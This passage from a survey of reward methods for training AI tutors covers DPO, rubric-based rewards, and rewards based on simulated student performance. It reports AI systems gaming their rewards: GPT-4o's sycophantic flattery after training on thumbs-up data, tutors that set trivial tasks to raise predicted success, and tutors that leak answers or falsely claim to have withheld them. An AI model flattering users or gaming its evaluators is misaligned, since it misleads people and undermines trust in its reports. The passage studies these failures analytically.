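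Written comments from 2024 give some idea of what the role-players noticed. Of 94 sampled explanations from people who preferred LearnLM, 32 mentioned whether the tutor gave away answers, compared with 15 of 80 from people who preferred another model. The second group was more likely to mention clarity, the amount of information or conversational style. One person found LearnLM patronizing, and another complained that it held back answers when the student clearly needed them.

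Google has continued with this approach. On 3 November 2026, it announced that a tutoring feature called Guided Learning would go to every Google Classroom, its platform for schools (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). The feature prompts students with step-by-step questions instead of giving them final answers. Google Cloud's page about LearnLM still cites the expert comparisons from 2024 and 2025 as evidence for its claims about the training.

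### Preferences without the people

Few research groups can afford to collect human preferences on this scale, so several have tried using language models to generate preferences instead.

Most of them also skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimization, or DPO. The method starts from the formula for the policy that best trades reward against drift, which multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales. Rearranged, the formula gives the score that a policy's probabilities imply:

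score = λ × log(new probability ÷ original probability) + constant

The constant is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Substituting these scores into the pairwise loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(λ log(new ÷ original, preferred reply) − λ log(new ÷ original, rejected reply))

The policy now acts as its own reward model, and ordinary training on a fixed set of pairs replaces the cycle of writing and scoring. For the loss to give the preferred reply a 75% probability of beating the rejected one, the policy's odds of writing the preferred reply rather than the rejected one must grow by a factor of 3^(1/λ), which is 9 when λ is 0.5 and 59,049 when λ is 0.1. This method is simpler, but the policy learns only from replies already in the data, not from its own attempts.

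*Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models* (Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to play both a biology student and a tutor. A small model trained on demonstrations also acted as tutor. Before replying, each tutor filled in a form stating how correct the student's answer was, which teaching action to take and how far the student had got with the current subproblem. Whenever the two forms differed, GPT-4's reply counted as preferred. Training on these pairs raised the accuracy of a Llama model's forms from 64% to 77% and a Mistral model's from 65% to 74%.

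Accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4, which also wrote the test conversations. The result shows that training on preference pairs teaches a model to match GPT-4's choices better than training on demonstrations alone, which fits the LearnLM team's finding. No teacher judged those choices, so the result doesn't show that they were good. On F1, a second measure that gives more weight to rare categories, the Llama model improved only from 0.51 to 0.57.

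In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) added the student's predicted performance to the score. They collected several candidate replies for each point in a maths dialogue, some from human tutors and some from language models of different sizes. Half of each reply's score was a separate model's estimate of the probability that the student's next answer would be correct. The other half was GPT-4o's overall mark for pedagogy. They paired replies whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and trained a small Llama model on 9,662 such pairs.

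| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | GPT-4o's mark out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Small model after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

The human tutors in this data were crowd workers, and many of their replies just told the student to try again, so the first row doesn't show how well expert teachers would do. The 0.65 also comes from the prediction model that chose the training pairs. As the problem with per-turn scores would suggest, the trained tutor raised the student's predicted chance of success mainly by setting easier tasks. In one dialogue about strawberries that cost $50 a dozen, it asked the student to divide 50 by 2, and the predicted chance of success was 0.84. GPT-4o's reply revealed half the solution and had a predicted chance of 0.59, yet GPT-4o as judge still scored it 10 out of 10.

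Scarlatos and colleagues argue that the tasks were usually more demanding than that division, and that breaking a problem into manageable steps is good teaching. It often is, but only the pedagogy mark discouraged trivial steps. Two university students who compared 50 replies from each source also favoured the trained model. But their rankings barely agreed (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement), and no real student used the tutor.

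The newest version of the idea gives the language models narrower tasks. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026), GPT-5 wrote a good reply to a mistaken solution, and GPT-4.1 then made the reply worse in one chosen way, for example by revealing the answer, missing the student's misconception or adding a factual error. This produced 29,390 pairs, each with a known reason for the preference. When Petukhova and colleagues inspected the pairs, they found that replies meant to be less clear were often paraphrases that were just as good, so they gave those pairs half weight. Without that inspection, any mislabelled pairs would have influenced the policy as much as correct ones.

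The preference stage didn't always help. When their smallest model was given only the conversation, DPO reduced the share of replies that GPT-5 judged factually correct from 43.1% to 32.9%. When the input also indicated whether the student's solution was correct, DPO raised the share slightly, from 56.1% to 58.3%. A tutor that can't tell whether the student is wrong may learn the style of a good correction but still get the content wrong.

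### Approval and learning

Every method in this section rewards approval, from either a rater or a language model standing in for one. Critics object that people can approve of a reply that teaches nothing. The best-known example of what rewarding approval can do is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT.

ChatGPT users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI used those marks as a reward in the update. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to look preferable without improving the response. That makes it a form of reward hacking in which the proxy is a person's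 approval.

OpenAI explained the failure twice. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It mentioned thumbs data as an ordinary part of training. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described thumbs data as an additional reward signal introduced in this update. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and others, including changes to memory and fresh data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable replies.

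The two accounts differ on how new the thumbs signal was, and neither isolates its effect. The episode is therefore good evidence that user approval can push a model towards flattery when other signals are too weak to counteract it, but not that the thumbs signal was the only cause. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, went further in remarks quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, calling any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

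Before OpenAI released the model, some of its expert testers noticed a problem that users' ratings had missed. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but these experts said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call". The experts hadn't identified sycophancy as such, and several were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

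Defenders of expert preference can cite this episode as support. A user who presses a button is judging a reply addressed to her, with no stated standard, and flattery works on her because she is its target. A rater in the LearnLM scheme judges a reply addressed to someone else against a written instruction. Warm praise for 3x + 4 = 21 might please the student, but it does not satisfy an instruction to ask a question that exposes her mistake. The arena results also support the defenders, since experts reading the transcripts found a difference between two tutors that had seemed equally helpful from the student's position.

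The difference is real, though smaller in training than in the evaluations. The LearnLM team describes the people who labelled its training replies only as raters, and lists teaching credentials only for those who took part in the evaluation. The training labels also apply to single turns, as in the preference training that makes chatbots answer too readily. The instruction helps here, because a rater can credit the tutor for asking the question as directed without seeing the student's answer. The rater is then trusting the teacher who wrote the instruction to know what will work.

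The people reading transcripts may have differed from the people playing students because the readers saw past what students find pleasant. But the readers may instead have rewarded conversations that look like good teaching to a teacher. Expert ratings fit both explanations equally well. A policy trained against a model of expert opinion will get better at producing conversations that look good to experts, whether or not students learn more from them. The LearnLM team wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how well its results would translate into learning. Answering that question takes studies that test students, such as the later classroom trial of LearnLM.

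## The case for rewarding written criteria

Two expert teachers can prefer the same tutor for different reasons, which a preference label doesn't record. Supporters of written criteria want the reasons written down before scoring starts. Hardly anyone would disagree about whether a reply states that x = 3, even if they disagree about whether it is good teaching. A judge can answer a list of such narrow questions, and a program can add up the answers. In their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to educational measurement, where rubrics make a marker's unstated standards explicit.

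Splitting a quality into separate criteria can also reduce random error in the judge's marks. If the errors on each criterion are equally large and unrelated, averaging nine marks cuts the typical error to a third, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of marks. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that affects all nine marks in the same way, such as a bias toward long replies.

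### From general principles to a list for each prompt

The early lists of criteria were short and general. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaced human labels with feedback from a language model guided by written principles. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that one principle was to choose the least racist or sexist response.

A principle like that applies to almost any conversation, which suits a company trying to prevent a few kinds of harm everywhere. But it doesn't help a judge choose between two replies to the algebra student who wrote 3x + 4 = 21. The worked solution and the question about x = 1 are equally free of racism, and a principle such as "be helpful" only restates the question of which reply helps the student more.

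Two groups had language models write new criteria for each prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the older approach for assuming that one fixed set of criteria can cover everything people ask for. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a fixed list and found that policies trained on generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than policies trained on criteria written for the prompt. Gunjal and colleagues think the generic criteria missed what each question required and the common ways of getting it wrong.

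### Adding up the marks

The formula in *Rubrics as Rewards* is a weighted sum:

score = total weight of the criteria the reply meets ÷ total weight of all the criteria

A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, "matches the known answer".

Suppose a rubric for the algebra student gives 3 points for asking a guiding question, 3 for naming the error and 1 for encouragement, and takes away 5 for revealing the answer. The weights add up to only 2. With a penalty of 8 they would add up to −1, and dividing a reply's points by that total would rank the worst replies highest. Gunjal and colleagues prevent this by wording each penalty as something the reply should avoid, so the last criterion becomes "does not reveal the answer", worth 5, and the total is 12.

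| Reply | Asks a guiding question (3) | Names the error (3) | Encourages (1) | Does not reveal the answer (5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The 3 multiplies the whole bracket. What happens to the 4?" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 11/12 |
| "Put x = 1 into both expressions. Do you get the same number?" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8/12 |
| "Good start! You forgot to multiply the 4, so x is 3. Can you see why?" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7/12 |
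| "Try again." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5/12 |
| "The 3 multiplies both terms, so 3x + 12 = 21 and x is 3." | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/12 |

This rubric reflects a disputed view of teaching. It scores a tutor who names the error above one who lets the student find it, because someone assigned a 3 to "names the error". A teacher who disagrees can see that number and change it, whereas in a reward model the same choice would be spread across billions of parameters.

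The table also shows two weaknesses. "Try again" scores higher than the worked solution, and that ranking is probably wrong for a student who first saw brackets that morning. The reply that begins "Good start!" earns 3 points for a question it has already answered, because in a weighted sum, meeting one criterion can't make another worthless.

Partial credit also lets GRPO learn from a group of replies that a strict judge would reject entirely. Suppose all eight replies to the student reveal the answer. Under the rubric, the five that are plain worked solutions score 3/12 and the three that add a question score 6/12. The advantages are then about −0.72 and +1.21, so training reinforces the replies that ask a question, though for now these also give the answer.

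Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured this effect on a different task, rewriting search queries. With a right-or-wrong reward, only 6.5% of groups contained any difference in score. With a reward that combined a rubric and a graded measure of the search results, 44% did, and the search results improved by up to 6%. More than half the groups still had no difference for the model to learn from. The graded search measure also creates differences, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the rubric.

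### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI collected about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, they showed OpenAI models a reference answer and had them write a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average.

One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric gives its highest weights to applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150, and slightly less to explaining why the first dose is only partial. With this rubric, even a judge that couldn't work out the safe dose can check whether a reply states it.

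Each criterion has a label that sets its weight: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). Training used GRPO. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion yes or no, and the formula adds up the weights of those marked yes. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single score out of ten. For comparison, they also trained policies on scores out of ten that the same judge gave without a rubric.

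Implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one overall mark, did best overall. Compared with marking without a rubric or reference answer, it raised scores by up to 31% on the medical benchmark HealthBench and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weights can be brittle. A judge that sees the whole rubric can detect when a reply asks a question and then answers it, but how it arrived at a mark of 6 is harder to inspect than a weighted sum.

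A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench, helps to show where the gain comes from:

| How the judge scored | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One mark, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| One mark, guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the top row the judge sees the reference answer, and in the bottom row only the model writing the rubric does. A rubric adds 8.1 points when neither of them has a reference answer and 4.2 when one of them does. But showing the judge a reference answer adds 7.8 points without a rubric. Much of a rubric's benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a correct answer contains, and there are other ways to do that.

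Two runs with apparently the same setup scored 35.9% and 37.2%, so small differences in these results mean little. The 34.8% for rubrics written by physicians is therefore about as good as the 35.9% for rubrics written by a model with reference answers.

The weights mattered less than one would expect from the formula. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so a longer list seemed to help. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the pitfalls made no difference because models are bad at predicting which mistakes are worth listing. Careless wording may also have contributed. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", so a judge that read it literally and gave it a positive weight would reward answers that leave the risks out.

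GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so the policies may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The policies trained without rubrics had the same advantage, which makes the comparison fairer. But HealthBench grades answers against rubrics, and only some of the policies were trained with them. GPQA-Diamond avoids both problems because its questions have known answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

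### The same judge with and without a checklist

Viswanathan and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that written criteria help. They had four small models of different sizes answer 130,000 real chatbot requests, which produced replies of uneven quality. A much larger model then listed the ways a reply could fail and wrote them as yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the questions were whether the text is in Spanish and whether it translates the whole sentence accurately.

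The large model scored each reply on every question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and Viswanathan and colleagues averaged the scores. Language models count letters badly, so when a short program could answer a question, such as whether the letter R appears at least three times, the researchers also averaged in the program's result. They kept the pairs of replies that differed most on at least one question and trained a small model on them with DPO instead of GRPO.

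They also ran the experiment without a checklist, using the same large model, nearly the same instructions and 25 scores per reply. In the results below, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a reply meets detailed constraints, and the other two benchmarks give the share of comparisons won against a version of GPT-4.

| Source of the training preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
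|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, a leading reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

Training on the judge's scores without the checklist made the model worse on all four benchmarks. Training with the checklist improved it on all four and on a fifth, IFEval. The programs explain only part of the difference, since a version without them still scored 73.8 on FollowBench.

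The claim in the paper's title is too strong as a general rule. Training with the Skywork reward model gave much better results than checklists on AlpacaEval and slightly better results on Arena-Hard. It also raised the InFoBench score, though by less than checklists did, and lowered the scores on FollowBench and IFEval. Checklists gave the most consistent gains. Skywork was also better at predicting which of two replies people prefer. It was right on 89.9% of a set of difficult chat comparisons, against 80.7% for checklist scores. A scorer can therefore agree with people more often and still be less useful for training on some tasks.

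Grading responses against checklists takes a lot of computation. It took about four days on eight H100 GPUs, while training the model on the results took about three hours. Using 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the grading to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit. In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so Viswanathan and colleagues added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly.

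### Scoring a whole tutoring conversation

A tutor's reply can meet every criterion even when the lesson as a whole fails to teach the student. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies written criteria to complete maths conversations between a tutor and a simulated student. Its judge marks eight dimensions: accuracy, answer leakage, completeness, cognitive load, guiding questions, prompts to reflect, adaptation to the student, and emotional support.

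The leakage criterion shows how much judgement a written criterion can contain. The tutor loses marks for supplying the answer or the decisive step before the student has had a fair chance to reason, but it may explain directly once the student has made enough attempts, stays stuck or asks for an explanation. The judge also receives a profile of the simulated student, which should help it decide when it is too early to explain, though real students don't come with such a profile.

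Completeness works as a gate:

score on each criterion = judge's mark × (1 if the tutoring is complete, 0 if it is not)

A tutor that asks questions for ten turns and then stops halfway through the problem gets no credit for the questions. This gate makes one criterion depend on another, which a weighted sum can't do. A similar gate on leakage would lower the "Good start!" reply's score from 7/12 to zero, but in PEARL leakage is an ordinary dimension, so good marks on other dimensions can offset a poor leakage score.

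Chang and colleagues also changed how the marks turn into an advantage. They average the marks within each dimension, round the result to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, compute a separate advantage for each dimension, and average the eight advantages. Rounding deals with GRPO's habit of magnifying tiny differences, because 0.70 and 0.71 both become 0.7. (Scores of 0.59 and 0.61 still end up two-tenths apart.)

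Computing a separate advantage for each dimension stops one dimension from dominating. Suppose four of eight conversations score 0.9 on leakage and the other four score 0.1, while on guiding questions four score 0.7 and four score 0.5. Adding the raw scores would make leakage count four times as much as questioning. With separate advantages, each dimension contributes +0.94 or −0.94. The drawback is that slightly better questions can make up for a much worse leak.

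Before reinforcement learning, the tutor was trained to imitate conversations written by a larger model. The PEARL judge's average score for the tutor rose from 79.6 to 81.5 after this imitation training, and to 92.9 after reinforcement learning. In the first versions, the average conversation also grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. Chang and colleagues then reduced the scores of longer conversations, but never by enough to move a score into a lower band, and the average length fell to 6.9 rounds.

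| Tutor | Score from PEARL's own judge | Score from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Teachers' preference for PEARL over this tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.6 | 69.1 | 66% |
| PEARL | 92.9 | 84.2 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.8 | 85.7 | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.9 | 90.4 | 41% |

The last column counts a tie as half a win. PEARL's own judge rated the trained tutor above GPT-5.1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and the teachers, who didn't know which tutor was which, rated it below. All three rated it above the starting model. In Gemini's ratings, training raised the score for controlling leakage from 41.1 to 76.5 and the score for prompting reflection from 37.0 to 82.6.

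The teachers are the most independent of the three, because an earlier Gemini model labelled the examples that trained PEARL's judge. But the teachers read conversations with simulated students, so the result doesn't directly measure how much a real student would learn. Chang and colleagues also didn't train a version on a single overall score per conversation. PEARL is therefore good evidence that training on written criteria can improve a tutor's conduct, but not that splitting up the score caused the improvement.

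### Who writes the criteria

Experts are the obvious people to write the criteria, but they are also the most expensive. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, or about 9.7 per conversation and 185 per physician. With as many criteria per prompt, a training set of 20,000 prompts would need about 194,000.

Language models write criteria far more cheaply than people do. When Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without reference answers, policies trained with those rubrics scored between 31.1% and 34.2% on HealthBench, below the 35.9% for rubrics based on reference answers. This is a problem for teaching because, unlike a maths exercise, a confused student's question has no reference answer, so a model writing a tutoring rubric has less to work from. Chen and colleagues also cite work showing that open-ended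 requests produce loosely defined rubrics, and that poor rubrics can mislead a reward model, not just fail to help it.

Bansal and colleagues need experts only once, to grade about 100 examples and explain each grade. The explanations become four weighted criteria. Before training starts, the team checks that a judge using these criteria ranks the examples as the experts did. A school could do the same with a hundred tutoring replies and a few experienced teachers. The method is meant for fields such as finance, where only an expert can tell good from bad, but the experiment used general-knowledge questions with known answers, so the method has not yet been shown to work in those fields.

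Models can also write new criteria during training, which helps because a fixed criterion stops being useful once every reply meets it. OnlineRubrics, a method from Chen and colleagues, compares the current policy's replies with those of a reference policy at each step and turns the differences into new criteria. Another system, DR Tulu, filters its criteria by how much the scores on them vary. A tutoring rubric might start with "does not reveal the answer" and later add "asks about the step where the student went wrong". Updating criteria this way requires extra computation throughout training, and the standard keeps changing, so a score of 0.8 in the first week may not mean the same as 0.8 in the third.

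### Principles with reasons attached

While researchers were making criteria narrower, AI companies were making their general rules broader. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give two main reasons for the change. They expect a highly capable model to use its judgement, as people expect experienced professionals to, instead of following "rigid checklists". They also think a narrow rule can teach a model more than the rule's writers intended.

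Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. By the same reasoning, a tutor trained never to state an answer, even to a student who has failed five times, might learn that the rule matters more than the student. Askell and colleagues call this reasoning their "present understanding", and Anthropic's announcement includes no experiment to support it. They keep firm rules for cases where a mistake would be so serious that predictability matters most.

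The document is still used to produce scores, since Anthropic says that Claude uses it to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. This resembles implicit aggregation, where a judge reads the whole text and gives one verdict. The success of that method in *Rubrics as Rewards* mildly supports the approach. Askell and colleagues accept that relying on judgement makes a model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. A teacher could find and dispute a score of 3 for "names the error", but not the weight a judge gives to one paragraph of a long document, because that weight isn't reported.

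OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. It now has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, current models don't yet fully follow the principles, and the company is exploring new training methods to help models absorb them.

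OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company argues that the right style depends on the user's language, culture and personal preferences. A criterion such as "encourages" in a fixed tutoring rubric has the same problem, because praise that helps one student may irritate another.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the Model Spec has changed much. He says that it still consists of rules for action, while Claude's constitution emphasizes character. He also complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases. Rubrics can also fail in hard cases, as Zhang and colleagues found with pairs of strong answers.

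## The case for rewarding what the student can do afterwards

Preferences and rubrics both score a tutor's conduct. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present a conversation as an example of good tutoring, but it shows what such scores can miss. In the problem, someone means to square a number on a calculator but presses the square-root key and gets 9. The student has to find what the right key would have given. The number was 81, so the answer is 81 squared, or 6,561. The trained tutor asks short questions, praises each step and leads the simulated student to 81 instead. It states that 81 is the correct answer, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and then congratulates the student on figuring it out alone.

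It looks like good tutoring, and a judge checking for questions and encouragement might well give it a high mark. Comparing the student's final answer with 6,561 would show the problem immediately. The third view is therefore that the score should come from testing the student after the tutor has talked to them.

The idea predates language-model tutors. *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* (2024) describes a policy for a probability tutor, trained on the logs of 2,716 real students. Its reward was the normalized learning gain:

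gain = (post-test − pre-test) ÷ √(1 − pre-test)

Full marks on either test count as 1. The division gives extra credit to students who start with little room to improve, so a rise from 0.75 to 0.95 scores 0.40, the same as a rise from 0.36 to 0.68. Collecting those logs took 13 semesters. Reinforcement learning for a language model requires many more scores than those logs provide, and the scores must be for the tutor's latest behaviour, which no old log contains. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore replaced the students with a language model.

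### How TutorRL computes its reward

Their system is called TutorRL. The tutor is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and the student is Llama-3.1-8B, which stays unchanged during training. The team chose 10,000 training problems and 500 test problems, each with a single numerical answer that the student could reach alone in 1% to 60% of attempts. On average, the student solved about 25% of them and the untrained tutor solved 66%. The tutor is given the problem but not its solution, so it sometimes has to teach a problem it can't solve.

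Each dialogue opens with either an attempt by the student or a message from the tutor. It runs for at most 16 turns, and the tutor can end it earlier. The student then writes eight complete solutions, and a program calculates the solve rate, which is the fraction that reach the known answer.

A 14-billion-parameter judge also reads the dialogue under two sets of instructions, twice each. One set asks whether the tutor revealed too much too early. The other asks about manner: whether the messages are short, whether the student does most of the talking, and whether the exchange sounds natural. All four verdicts must be favourable, or the dialogue counts as rejected:

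reward = solve rate − λ × (1 if any verdict is a rejection, otherwise 0)

Here λ is the penalty for bad pedagogy, which the developers set by hand. It is unrelated to the λ that weighted the KL penalty earlier. Suppose one tutor tells the algebra student that x is 3, and she then succeeds in all eight of her attempts. Another tutor asks her to try x = 1, all four verdicts are favourable, and she succeeds in four of her eight attempts.

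| Dialogue | Solve rate | Verdict | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 0.75 | Reward at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her the answer | 1.0 | rejected | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Asks about x = 1 | 0.5 | accepted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ranking of the two dialogues flips at λ = 0.5, and GRPO makes the flip abrupt because it magnifies small gaps in reward. In a group of eight with four of each dialogue, each telling dialogue gets an advantage of +0.94 at λ = 0.49 and −0.94 at λ = 0.51. Real groups contain a mixture of solve rates, so the change is more gradual over a whole run.

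Above λ = 1, a rejected dialogue can never outscore an accepted one, because solve rates differ by at most 1. Raising λ further makes differences among the accepted dialogues count for less, so the tutor learns more about avoiding rejection and less about helping. In a group with two rejected dialogues at a solve rate of 1, three accepted ones at 0.75 and three accepted ones at 0.25, raising λ from 1 to 1.5 shrinks the gap in advantage between the better and worse accepted dialogues from 1.53 to 0.97.

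Requiring four favourable verdicts makes it hard for a leak to go undetected, but it also penalises some good teaching. If each verdict wrongly rejected a good dialogue one time in ten, independently of the others, about a third of good dialogues would incur the penalty.

A run covered only about a fifth of the training problems, with eight dialogues per problem. It produced roughly 16,000 dialogues, 128,000 test solutions and 64,000 verdicts. This took 48 hours on four GPUs and cost about $400. The reward also includes smaller terms for format, including a bonus of 0.1 for ending a dialogue before the turn limit. This bonus is nearly as large as the reward for one extra correct solution out of eight (0.125), so the tutor has some incentive to finish early.

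### What the penalty changed

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained separate tutors with different penalties. The pedagogy score in the table comes from MathTutorBench, a benchmark whose scoring model was not part of the reward.

| Penalty λ | Rise in solve rate (points) | Dialogues with leaked solution | Pedagogy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained tutor | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
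| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

With no penalty, training tripled the leak rate. The student's solve rate ended up near 60%, a little below the tutor's 66%. Copying would produce roughly this result, because a student who copies is right about as often as the tutor.

A penalty of λ = 0.5 removed most of the leaking, cutting it by 64 points while lowering the solve rate by only 5. Raising λ to 1.5 cut leaking by another 20 points but lowered the solve rate by almost 10 more. The model leaked more at λ = 1.0 than at 0.75. That difference is too big to be sampling error on 500 test problems, so it probably reflects variation between training runs. The overall trade-off looks solid, but developers can't use the table to choose between two neighbouring penalties.

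Gemma 3, a different model from the training judge, measured the leaks in the table. This guards against a tutor scoring well only because it has learned the training judge's quirks. But both judges used the same written instructions, so any gap in those instructions affects both.

The team also tried a "hard" version, in which a rejected dialogue gets a fixed reward of −λ however well the student does afterwards. At λ = 1, this version raised the solve rate by 12.6 points with 5.3% leakage, or by 20.5 points with 6.9% leakage when the tutor could think privately before each message. When the team dropped the solve rate and rewarded only the judges' approval of the tutor's conduct, leakage fell to 3.4%, but the student gained only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor. This is probably the paper's best evidence for measuring the tutor's effect on the student.

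### Comparison with other tutors

Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a tutor built on expert preference, leaked the solution in only 0.9% of dialogues and had the highest pedagogy score of any model tested, 6.8. Its conduct was better than that of every TutorRL model, but it raised the student's solve rate by 4.3 points, less than any of them did.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that LearnLM too often withholds information students need. That may be right, but the comparison favours their own tutor, which was trained with this student model and this kind of test, while LearnLM was trained with neither. A defender of expert preference could also question whether we can infer much about learning from an 8-billion-parameter model that answers with the conversation in its context.

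The comparison with other ways of training the same Qwen model is fairer. The team trained two tutors on dialogues that had been generated in advance and scored by the judges, so neither tutor talked to the student during training. One imitated about 14,000 accepted dialogues. The other learned from 36,000 pairs of better and worse dialogues, using a version of DPO for whole conversations.

| Training | Rise in solve rate (points) | Leaked solution | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH500 |
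|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3% | 77.9 | 86.8 | 75.4 |
| Imitation | 8.9 | 36.0% | 79.3 | 79.5 | 66.0 |
| Preference pairs | 16.4 | 35.6% | 78.0 | 87.0 | 76.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (hard, λ = 1) | 12.6 | 5.3% | 77.3 | 86.1 | 73.6 |

Both tutors trained on fixed data leaked answers more often than the untrained model, even though the data favoured dialogues that the judges had accepted. This supports training the tutor on dialogues it produces as it learns. On one MathTutorBench test of scaffolding, however, the imitating tutor's replies beat human teachers' replies 64% of the time, compared with 57% for TutorRL at λ = 1.25.

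The last three columns are general benchmarks. MMLU covers exam questions across many subjects, GSM8K has school word problems, and MATH500 has harder mathematics. Imitation substantially lowered the model's mathematics scores, while reinforcement learning and preference pairs lowered them little or not at all. The paper concludes that its method preserves reasoning, but these scores are only for the hard version. On MathTutorBench's own problem-solving test, the λ = 0.75 tutor fell from 87% to 79%, almost as far as the imitating tutor (77%), while the λ = 1.25 tutor scored 83%. The tutors also remained very poor at correcting mistakes on that benchmark, with 4% accuracy before training and 4% to 7% after. Evidently the tutor didn't have to get better at this for the student to do better on the retest.

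### The same reward for other qualities

Teaching isn't the only quality that shows up in someone else's later state. *StudentSim* (2026) trains a chess tutor by rewarding the quality of the move that a simulated student makes after hearing its advice. The project offers this as a proof of concept. CollabLLM, the system from Wu and colleagues that made models less passive, scores a simulated conversation like this:

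score = success at the task − a charge for length (at most 1) + a judge's mark for interactivity

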